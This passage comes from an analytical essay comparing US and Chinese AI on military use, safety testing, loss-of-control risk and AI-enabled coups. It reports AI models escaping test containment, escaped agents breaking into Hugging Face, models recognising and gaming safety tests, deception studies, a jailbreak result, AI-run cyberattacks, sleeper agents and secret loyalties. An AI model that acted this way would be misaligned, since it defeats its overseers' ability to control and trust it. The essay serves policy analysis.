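Finally, a fair comparison has to allow for the fact that, unlike China, the United States could send an army to the other side of the world throughout this period. One correction is to compare only wars close to home. American invasions of the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama killed several thousand people, far fewer than China's border wars. But this correction probably favours the United States, because its neighbours were too weak to fight back for long.

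On this evidence, the United States is more likely to fight a war far from its own territory, and China is more likely to attack Taiwan or use force against its other neighbours. Which country is the greater military threat today therefore depends on where a person lives. A Chinese lead in AI could give China the ability to fight far from its own territory too, and nobody knows how it would use that ability.

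### How both armies use AI

The United States has already used AI in a major war. Its Maven system, which Palantir supplies, helps officers find and choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

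The cause of the strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

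More than one of these explanations could be true. Software can work correctly but select a building using old information, and an officer in a hurry can approve the strike without checking it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. A hundred officers working around the clock would have almost two and a half hours for each target, but ten would have less than 15 minutes. The value of requiring a human to decide therefore depends on how much time and information that person has.

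The Chinese army has had no war in which it could make a mistake like the one at Minab, so its record is no evidence that it would be more careful. Its plans for AI are just as ambitious. It expects AI to transform warfare, and its main concept for fighting the United States relies on AI to combine data from all its forces and find weak points in the American military. As of 2024, it was buying both commercial AI products and systems built for military use. The Department of War thought many of the advertised abilities were modest or still only goals. Most of the drones that supposedly used AI still needed people to steer them or to program fixed targets in advance. At an air show that November, Chinese companies displayed a fighter jet meant to command a group of drones, and launchers for drone swarms.

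Hacking is the form of Chinese coercion that a lead in AI could most quickly extend to the whole world, because it doesn't need a distant base or a large navy. Chinese hackers have broken into American power, water and transport networks, probably so that they could disrupt them in a war. Then in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work.

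AI could also make both governments more willing to fight by replacing soldiers with machines, because fewer deaths would mean less public opposition. Casualties turned many Americans against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and many Chinese soldiers are their parents' only child because of the former one-child policy.

### Whether a lead makes war likelier

A country that is falling behind in AI may attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should expect rivals to believe it too. If China thought an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might pre-emptively attack data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited.

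Suppose that the country behind thinks its rival has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage, which would do it harm L. An attack has a probability q of preventing this and would cost C. Attacking makes sense if

p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. If p is 10 percent and q is 50 percent, the attack prevents an expected harm of 5, which is less than C, so waiting is better. If p rises to 60 percent, the attack prevents an expected harm of 30, so attacking is better. But if the leader then protects its data centres well enough to cut q to 20 percent, the expected harm prevented falls to 12, and waiting is better again.

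A growing lead therefore makes the other country more desperate, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed and the leader's retaliation more damaging. The danger is greatest when a country expects to fall far behind but can still act to prevent it. This is a problem for Anthropic's favoured scenario, in which the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. Even if a lead that large is safe, China could attack while it is still growing. In a close race, a country that still thinks it can win has less reason to attack.

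It is also unclear whether p should be high at all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks AGI won't end nuclear deterrence. He argues that to attack safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in reality. The enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from networks or find other ways to deliver them. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of losing their deterrent could be enough to start a war.

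Sarah Kreps, another contributor, therefore thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks speed encourages both sides to cut corners. Openness would help only if it reassured a worried government. If it clearly showed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would make an attack more likely.

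If China took the lead, the United States would be the country deciding whether to attack. Its record is mixed. It bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. But the United States let China test its first bomb in 1964, and it did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when no other country had nuclear weapons. Any extra risk of war under a Chinese lead would therefore depend partly on how Washington reacted.

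### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that American companies use for AI. Some people think this protects the island, because a war could destroy the factories or cut them off from the foreign machines and materials they need. China would suffer too, since it depends on Taiwanese chips. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to evade export controls and get about two million parts for AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

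But as export controls become more effective, China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan. If it can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, a war that stopped production would hurt American AI companies much more than Chinese ones. The American lead depends heavily on having more compute. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so China would not catch up at once, but the United States would find it much harder to pull further ahead. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American advantage might see the loss of the factories as a reason for war. It could stop the supply of chips by blockading the island, without bombing or capturing any factories. The Chinese navy practised a blockade in both of its large exercises around Taiwan in 2024.

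## Which country is likelier to lose control of its AI

An AI system could also do enormous harm that no government intended if people lost control of it. So even someone who expects Beijing and Washington to use AI equally badly has reason to ask which of them is more likely to let that happen.

That depends on how often a country's companies build dangerous systems, whether anyone notices, and whether anyone then stops them. If n is the chance that someone notices a danger in time and s is the chance that they then stop it, the chance that the danger gets through is

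1 − n × s

Suppose one country notices 80 percent of dangers and acts on 40 percent of those, while another notices 40 percent and acts on 80 percent of those. Both fail to act on 68 percent of the dangers. People who trust America more on this question usually argue that it would notice more dangers, while people who trust China more usually argue that it would stop more of those it notices. Both groups could be right without having shown which country is safer.

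### How safe the models are

The most familiar evidence against Chinese labs dates from 2025. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 percent.

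CAISI's figures concern misuse, in which a model does what a criminal asks, rather than loss of control, in which it does something nobody asked for. A lab that neglects one problem may well neglect the other, but a model's willingness to help criminals doesn't show that it is likely to escape its makers' control. The comparison also covers only one Chinese model and one jailbreak. CAISI's newer evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, measured ability and cost but not safety.

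In a larger count that appeared in October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only nine models had results by launch day. Three of those nine launch documents covered the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The companies may have done more tests in private. The count also leaves out American companies, so it doesn't show whether they publish results more often.

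Chinese testers have found plenty of weaknesses themselves. In July 2025 CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT did not name the models in most of its results, so customers could not use those results to choose a safer model.

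Britain's AI Security Institute published the newest official test of a Chinese model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. Moonshot's model did about as well as a leading American model from June at breaking into three simulated computer networks, and it refused none of the hacking tasks. Moonshot had already published the model's weights in November. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and Moonshot can't take the copies back.

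Misuse and loss of control overlap most in models with open weights. If a company discovers that a model on its own computers behaves dangerously, it can switch the model off, but nobody can switch off thousands of copies on other people's computers. At least seven Chinese developers make highly capable models and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a Washington think tank's assessment. The best American models stay on their developers' servers. If dangerous behaviour was discovered only after release, this difference could matter more than any test score.

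Chinese labs have become more careful, though from a low starting point. In August 2026 Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). That autumn Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department, DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from cheating on tasks to get a better score, and Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for hacking. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro still refused nothing in the British test.

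Concordia also tests leading models, and its results are more directly relevant to loss of control. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August its risk scores rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Such tests are also becoming harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

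Models from both countries have already escaped containment. Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which mentioned similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face investigated using a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for this. None of these incidents shows that a model had a lasting plan to escape human control, but they do show that American labs have not solved containment, despite their published tests.

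### Whether censorship teaches models to lie

Chinese chatbots have to follow the Communist Party's line on subjects such as the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. Some people think this makes the models more dangerous, because a model rewarded in training for hiding what it has learned may become good at deceiving people in general. On this view, it could use that skill later if it developed aims of its own.

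Some evidence supports the first step. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that politically sensitive facts often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but were missing or reworded in its answers. Safety researchers worry about this kind of gap between what a model works out and what it tells people.

There is little evidence that censorship leads to a general talent for lying. In one comparison of open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 percent. The only two American models, both from OpenAI, had rates of 47 and 59 percent. Other researchers had models play LieCraft, a cooperation game in which players have hidden roles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best at deception, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all the Chinese models were worse at it.

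Neither result is conclusive, because the two OpenAI models were older and much smaller than GLM-5, and the models that played LieCraft are long out of date. The first study also measured how often models deceive, while LieCraft measured how well they do it. A model that rarely lies but does it very well might be more dangerous than a clumsy one that lies all the time. Nobody has yet shown that Chinese models are better at deception than their general ability would predict.

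Much of this censorship is also closer to refusal than to lying. When asked about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek replies that the topic is beyond its scope, much as an American model refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine. Developers everywhere train models to avoid some subjects and treat others in an approved way.

A stronger objection to political censorship is that it changes what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to forbidden opinions as well as dangerous machines. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what China calls AI safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A lab could pass every political test without knowing whether its model would resist being shut down.

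### Chinese safety research and rules

In the discussion under Tomás B.'s post, Jackson Wagner asked where China's equivalents of METR and the British institute were, and whether anyone had ever resigned from a Chinese lab over safety, as several people had from OpenAI. Mitchell Porter replied with figures from Concordia's May 2024 survey, which showed that China had a small AI safety field. Chinese researchers were then publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, and 11 research groups wrote a large share of them.

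China has since founded CnAISDA, a counterpart to the British institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the Chinese government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was still economic growth through AI.

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since at least 2024. Their first AI safety framework, in September that year, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second version, a year later, added that AI's intelligence might suddenly leap, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third, in September 2026, covered AI that improves itself, deceives its testers or escapes from a closed environment. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China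 Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing official concern about the abuse of open models.

But as SecurityLab points out, the third framework sets no binding limits for the most powerful models, and China's rules mostly govern applications, content and agents rather than the training of new models. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near future.

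The rules for agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, go further. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. According to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of State Security also published a guide to the dangers of an agent called OpenClaw when it became popular. The guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", drew more than a million views on one social network.

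American rules are not clearly stricter than China's. The federal scheme for vetting models before release is voluntary, and companies can rewrite their own promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The United States is ahead on safety mostly because its companies publish more test results and let more outsiders examine their models. A government or a company could reverse that within months.

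### Who would notice

In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, Erich Grunewald argued that state secrecy and censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents, near misses and reckless decisions in a Chinese AI project. His example was China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another commenter replied that the best labs publish little wherever they are, so they are equally opaque.

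The opposing argument is that the CCP watches its companies so closely that it would notice trouble first. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih was almost certain that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters has the power to shut things down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people. Shih was inferring this from how the party treats the internet and had no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

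Chernobyl shows why close state surveillance may not be enough. In April 1986 operators at the Soviet nuclear plant pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor exploded. The tips of its control rods had briefly sped up the reaction they were supposed to stop. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators. The KGB had reported defects in Chernobyl's construction as early as 1979. The state had informers and information, but the people who needed the information didn't receive it or weren't persuaded by it. The government admitted the accident two days after the explosion, after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation.

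COVID is a closer test, because China had built a warning system for such an emergency. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it set up a network that let hospitals report dangerous infections straight to Beijing. In December 2019 local officials in Wuhan kept cases out of the network. On 3 January 2020 police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Beijing did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. Three days later it shut down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

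A worried employee of a Chinese AI lab would face the same problem as the doctors in Wuhan. Warning the public would be dangerous, so the employee would have to tell superiors and hope they passed the warning on. That would work well if Beijing wanted to know and the officials in between had no reason to hide the news, but those officials would probably be the ones who had promised Beijing a successful model.

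American institutions can miss dangers too. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total to 346 deaths. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States followed two days later, after most of the world. China had less to lose by grounding a foreign company's plane, so this doesn't prove that its regulators are braver. But a free press and independent courts didn't prevent the second crash, and mostly helped people find out afterwards what Boeing had known.

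AI companies can also discourage their staff from speaking out. In 2024 reporters revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity, and in 2025 California passed a law that protects AI workers who report serious dangers. Reporters and lawmakers in China would not have had the same freedom to act.

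The best evidence for Grunewald's view comes from the American failures that became public in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by two outside researchers of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several gaps and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI then began monitoring that too. The same month, the British institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, about an Anthropic model that attacked a real software project during a test, apparently without causing harm.

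No outside group is known to have had similar access to a Chinese lab's internal systems. Chinese standards allow outside assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic has. Counts of incidents are therefore misleading, because a country that investigates its labs and publishes the results will seem to have more failures than one that doesn't, even if its labs are safer.

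### Who would stop in time

Shih's main argument is that the CCP cares above all about staying in power, and is very afraid that someone inside or outside the party will use AI to undermine it. The party therefore wants a way to stop everything, and considers this as important as the AI itself. Shih expects it to place people in government agencies and in companies that use AI, ready to stop the systems. On this view, someone who fears an uncontrolled AI could find the party's obsession with power reassuring, even if they dislike the party.

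Shih relies partly on a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the member of China's top leadership who oversees science and technology. Ding compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also said China would not join reckless international competition, according to AI Safety in China. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control.

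But the same hunger for power also makes the party want the strongest AI it can get. Shih says that Xi badly wants to win the competition with the United States, and that the government will spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek find chips. The more the army and police depended on a system, the harder it would be for the party to shut it down. American leaders don't want to lose power to a machine either, so that motive alone hardly distinguishes the two countries.

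What the party fears also differs from what an uncontrolled AI would do. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih's example was a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Officials looking for forbidden content would spot that quickly, but an AI that was deceiving its makers would have good reason to give loyal answers. And if the party mainly fears that rivals will use AI against it, it may put its own AI in charge of watching them, which would give an unreliable system more power.

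China has stopped companies and technologies before, at great cost. After blocking Ant Group's stock-market launch in 2020, it began a campaign against technology companies that wiped more than a trillion dollars off their value. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, it reduced train speeds and suspended approval of new lines, though this followed public anger at officials who had buried part of the wreckage. In both cases the government could see the threat clearly. But it has never had to give up a technology that it thought its main rival was about to master.

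Some Chinese rules already slow the use of AI. Courts have ruled in favour of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. If a company can't dismiss the people whose work an AI does, it saves less money by buying the AI. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China has also banned virtual romantic partners for minors. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion, someone harmed by AI software has to show that the provider was at fault, but providers must take more care the more independently their system acts, and the standard is harsher for robots (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

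These rules suggest that Beijing will accept some economic cost to protect jobs and social order. They do much less to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous model could cause trouble inside a lab long before any customer used it. The government also wants AI to spread fast. It plans for adoption of new smart devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

The corresponding claim about the United States, that its labs never slow down, was fair until the summer of 2026. In March 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking labs to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company would not train GPT-5 "for some time". But OpenAI seems to have begun work on its next large model, which became GPT-4.5, around June 2023.

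The claim is now out of date. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It then cut off live internet access for training its most advanced models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its alignment standards.

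OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions while its rivals kept working, but the interruptions were short. The second pause lasted 11 days, and a successor to the cancelled model came out in November. The company decided for itself when to stop and start again. A lab that was less cautious, or closer to bankruptcy, could have carried on without breaking any federal rule.

Neither government seems eager to impose a longer halt. When Anthropic's chief executive and others called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence", the White House's new term for AI in general, and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but they didn't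 agree to slow down. The channel could let one government warn the other about an escaped system if officials in both countries first reported bad news to their own leaders.

If a Chinese lab had the world's most capable model today, it would probably be somewhat more likely than an American lab to lose control of it. Chinese labs publish fewer tests, are more willing to release weights that nobody can take back, and work in a country where bad news spreads slowly. Beijing can halt a company within days, which partly offsets these problems, but only if someone recognises the danger and dares to report it. This estimate is uncertain because there is little evidence about Chinese labs, and it could change quickly if Beijing required outside tests before release or if American companies stopped publishing their failures.

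Chinese labs have also never had to handle the world's most capable model. The leader usually meets new dangers first, and others can learn from its accidents. Chinese developers could read about OpenAI's escaped agents and prepare for similar behaviour in their own models. If China led, its labs would lose that warning, and the rest of the world would depend on Beijing to share what those labs learned. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Mythos. It might let the lab release the model with little interference, give it to ministries and trusted companies first, or keep it inside labs and ministries, so that outsiders heard only rumours of what it could do.

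## What either country would do with lasting power

Suppose instead that people keep control of superintelligence, and that whoever commands it can stay in power for as long as they like. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is one of the few detailed answers to what would happen next. It appeared on the EA Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. OscarD works on international AI policy but has no special expertise on China, and he wondered whether he preferred an American lead only because he has more American friends. He concluded that an American lead would be better, though he expects life under the CCP to be more pleasant than many people fear.

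### Why life under a secure CCP might be bearable

OscarD judges a future mainly by the welfare of everyone who will ever live, who could include trillions of people or conscious computer programs spread across space. By that measure, today's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs is tragic but a tiny part of the total, and even the disappearance of a people counts as a small loss. In a future led by China, nearly everyone would probably be culturally Han Chinese, as most of China's people are now, because the government would have assimilated minorities by force or left them out when it settled space. OscarD admits that his conclusion looks much worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

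He also thinks the government might become less repressive. Rulers silence critics because they fear losing power. If everybody knew that nobody could overthrow the government, a protest would no longer threaten it. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to watch what people said.

OscarD himself doubts this, because dictatorships have rarely relaxed even when firmly in control. China's recent history supports his doubt, since the CCP became more repressive under Xi Jinping while the country grew richer and stronger. AI would also make it easier to silence critics, so a ruler might keep doing it for a very small gain in safety, or just to avoid hearing complaints.

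The economy might do better than it did under earlier communist governments. Central planners have usually failed because they could not gather and use all the information that prices carry in a market. A superintelligence might be able to do so, and OscarD thinks it would at least avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. That industrial campaign under Mao caused a famine that killed tens of millions.

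Evidence on how happy people are in China is limited and mixed. A commenter called Arepo looked up the World Happiness Report, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scored 5.9, close to South Korea and Malaysia, and ranked 68th of 147 countries. It came first in a 2023 Ipsos poll, but that poll was conducted online, which leaves out many of the rural poor. These figures suggest that most Chinese people find life tolerable under a government that still needs their work, but we can't infer from them how it would treat people it no longer needed.

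### Why a bearable future might still be a great loss

OscarD's main objection to CCP rule is that it would stop people from discovering better values. Over the past few centuries, many societies came to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He expects the best futures to require more such changes, including some that would seem strange today. People are more likely to discover better values where they can argue openly, and a few party leaders with unlimited power would have little reason to listen to them.

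How much this matters depends on how far an ordinary good future falls short of the best one. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Its paper *No Easy Eutopia* defines the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible. By the paper's definition, the best future is more than twice as good as a merely pleasant one if a 50 percent chance of the best future and a 50 percent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the pleasant one.

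Suppose that the best future is worth 100, that an open society has a 20 percent chance of reaching it, and that a closed one has a 2 percent chance. If each society otherwise ends up with a pleasant future worth 10, the expected values are

open: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28

closed: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.8

The open society does more than twice as well. But if the pleasant future is worth 80, the results are nearly equal, at 84 and 80.4. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why someone who would be satisfied with peace, health and plenty for all has much less reason to worry about this than OscarD does.

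Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) rejects the view that even a world dictator would probably reach a great future because a superintelligent adviser could explain what is right. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and a dictator could do the same with AI. Even if the adviser were honest, the dictator might find its conclusions repulsive and ignore them.

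Sharing power among many people helps because they can bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a comfortable human civilisation, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take our galaxy and the minority all the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the minority view. If one person in 100 held it, a group of ten chosen at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone who did.

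### Taiwan and the credit for moral progress

OscarD concludes that the problem is the CCP's system of government and not "Chinese values", though his essay could easily be read as a claim that Chinese people are worse at moral thinking. He points to Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but scores far better on liberalism, pluralism and new moral ideas. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, before any other country in Asia and only 32 years after martial law ended.

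Taiwan's history is strong evidence that Chinese culture is compatible with open debate. It also shows that a dictatorship can reform, since the party that imposed martial law later allowed free elections. The comparison is imperfect, because Taiwan is richer than China, spent 50 years under Japanese rule and has long depended on American protection. In the comments, the user titotal similarly argued that the beliefs of China's leaders have changed massively several times in a century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could let the people in power prevent such changes. If the CCP had locked in its rule in 1970, it would have preserved a very different China from today's.

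Other commenters thought he gave the West too much credit. Kiara asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger there, and OscarD admitted this was more of an impression. Joseph Chu mentioned Mohism, a Chinese school of thought from more than 2,000 years ago that judged actions by whether they benefited everyone, much as utilitarians do now.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that harmful moral ideas are also more common in the West, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. He might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future despite his family's history with the party. David Althaus responded with a survey. After he and a colleague removed careless answers, 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently supported eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese respondents had failed the checks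 for carelessness, so the remaining Chinese answers might be less reliable too. The survey is weak evidence that Chinese people are more vengeful, but it undermines the assumption that a mostly non-religious country would be free of beliefs in eternal punishment.

Forethought has a more basic doubt about moral progress. People raised with modern values naturally think history has moved in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, people might now see the spread of less individualistic values as progress. Some changes also look like moral decline. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but they killed more than 70 billion land animals in 2025. Women and ethnic minorities won rights partly by organising and protesting. Farmed animals can't do this, and conscious computer programs might not be able to either if companies designed them never to complain.

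An American victory might therefore not help those who can't speak for themselves. Kevin Xia suggested that China could even replace meat with alternatives sooner than the US, because of its practical attitude to technology. Seven American states have banned the sale of meat grown from cells, in some cases temporarily, while China has included it in a national plan for farming research.

These objections weaken the claim that Western values are better. They weaken OscarD's argument for open debate less, because someone who doubts that today's values are right has more reason to want people to stay free to change them. But that argument supports an American lead only if America continues to allow open debate.

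### How a US lead could become one person's rule

America might not stay open, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower fellow citizens as well as foreigners. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how this could happen.

Stable democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who plans a coup needs many people to join in, and each has to believe that enough others will. AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people, just as it could replace a dictator's human enforcers. The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in some past coups when plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

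Forethought describes three ways for a small group to get the loyal machines it needs.

The first way for a president to get obedient military robots is to demand them openly. A president is the lawful commander of the armed forces and can argue that the robots should obey presidential orders. Engineers might train them to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. If a rival power were arming quickly, officials might deploy the robots before anyone had settled that question.

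A company's leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal to himself or herself. After replacing most of the staff with obedient AI, the leader could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Years later the army might buy robots designed by these models. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true behaviour until a trigger appears. Inspectors would struggle to find a better-hidden version if the company's AI was more capable than their own.

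Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. If AI research sped up greatly, a handful of executives or officials could have far better hacking, weapons design and political strategy than anyone else in the months between a model's first use inside a company and its release. They could take over the army's machines by hacking, or secretly build their own. They might also gain power without an obvious coup, by using the AI's advice to win elections and find loopholes in the constitution.

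A company could also become too rich to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth keeps speeding up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose that the size of an economy after t years is

1 / (T − t)

where T is 10 for the leading company and 11 for the rest of the economy. The company starts 10 percent ahead of the others. After nine years it is twice their size, and after 9.9 years it is 11 times their size, although they are only a year behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never have changed. No real company could follow this curve to its end, because it would need infinite resources, but even a few years of such growth could make a company richer than its government.

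Governments might not resist AI companies' growing power, because they could come to depend on those companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies may become as capable of spying and hacking as a state, without any democratic checks, and could gain power unintentionally as governments rely on them for critical work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the balance between companies and the state is still unsettled. An American lead could end with a president, a chief executive or a small committee in charge. The same methods would work in China, where an ambitious general or an AI company's founder might use them against the Communist Party.

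### What could still protect American democracy

People who prefer a US lead can accept all this and still argue that it is more likely to turn out well. US presidents face elections and term limits, while China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018. Congress controls spending, and courts can rule against the government. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send the National Guard into Chicago while a legal challenge continued, and in February 2026 it struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law.

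Federalism spreads power further. The states and about 10,000 mostly local offices run American elections. After losing the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, a fellow Republican, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there. The official refused. Anyone trying to overturn a national election would have to persuade or get around many such officials at once, some from the other party.

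Changes of government also give politicians a selfish reason to limit their own power. A party that builds an army of robots loyal to the president may soon have to hand it to an opponent. Forethought argues more generally that even powerful people should want strong protections, because they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. China has no opposition party that could inherit the robots, though rival factions within the CCP might have similar fears.

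But most of these protections depend on people who can say no, and they take time to work. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on coups, warns that elections may come too rarely to have much influence. If AI compressed ten years of change into one, a president's four-year term would contain 40 years of change. Governments would also lose an economic reason to look after their citizens if most tax came from AI companies. Some oil-rich countries already have this problem.

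AI could also help democracy. Hadshar thinks that competition between companies might give ordinary people access to very capable AI, and that AI could make governments more transparent. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that no single person be able to command enough machines to stage a coup, and that outside experts inspect models for secret loyalties. These rules would be easier to enforce in a country where a legislature, a court or a rival company can object.

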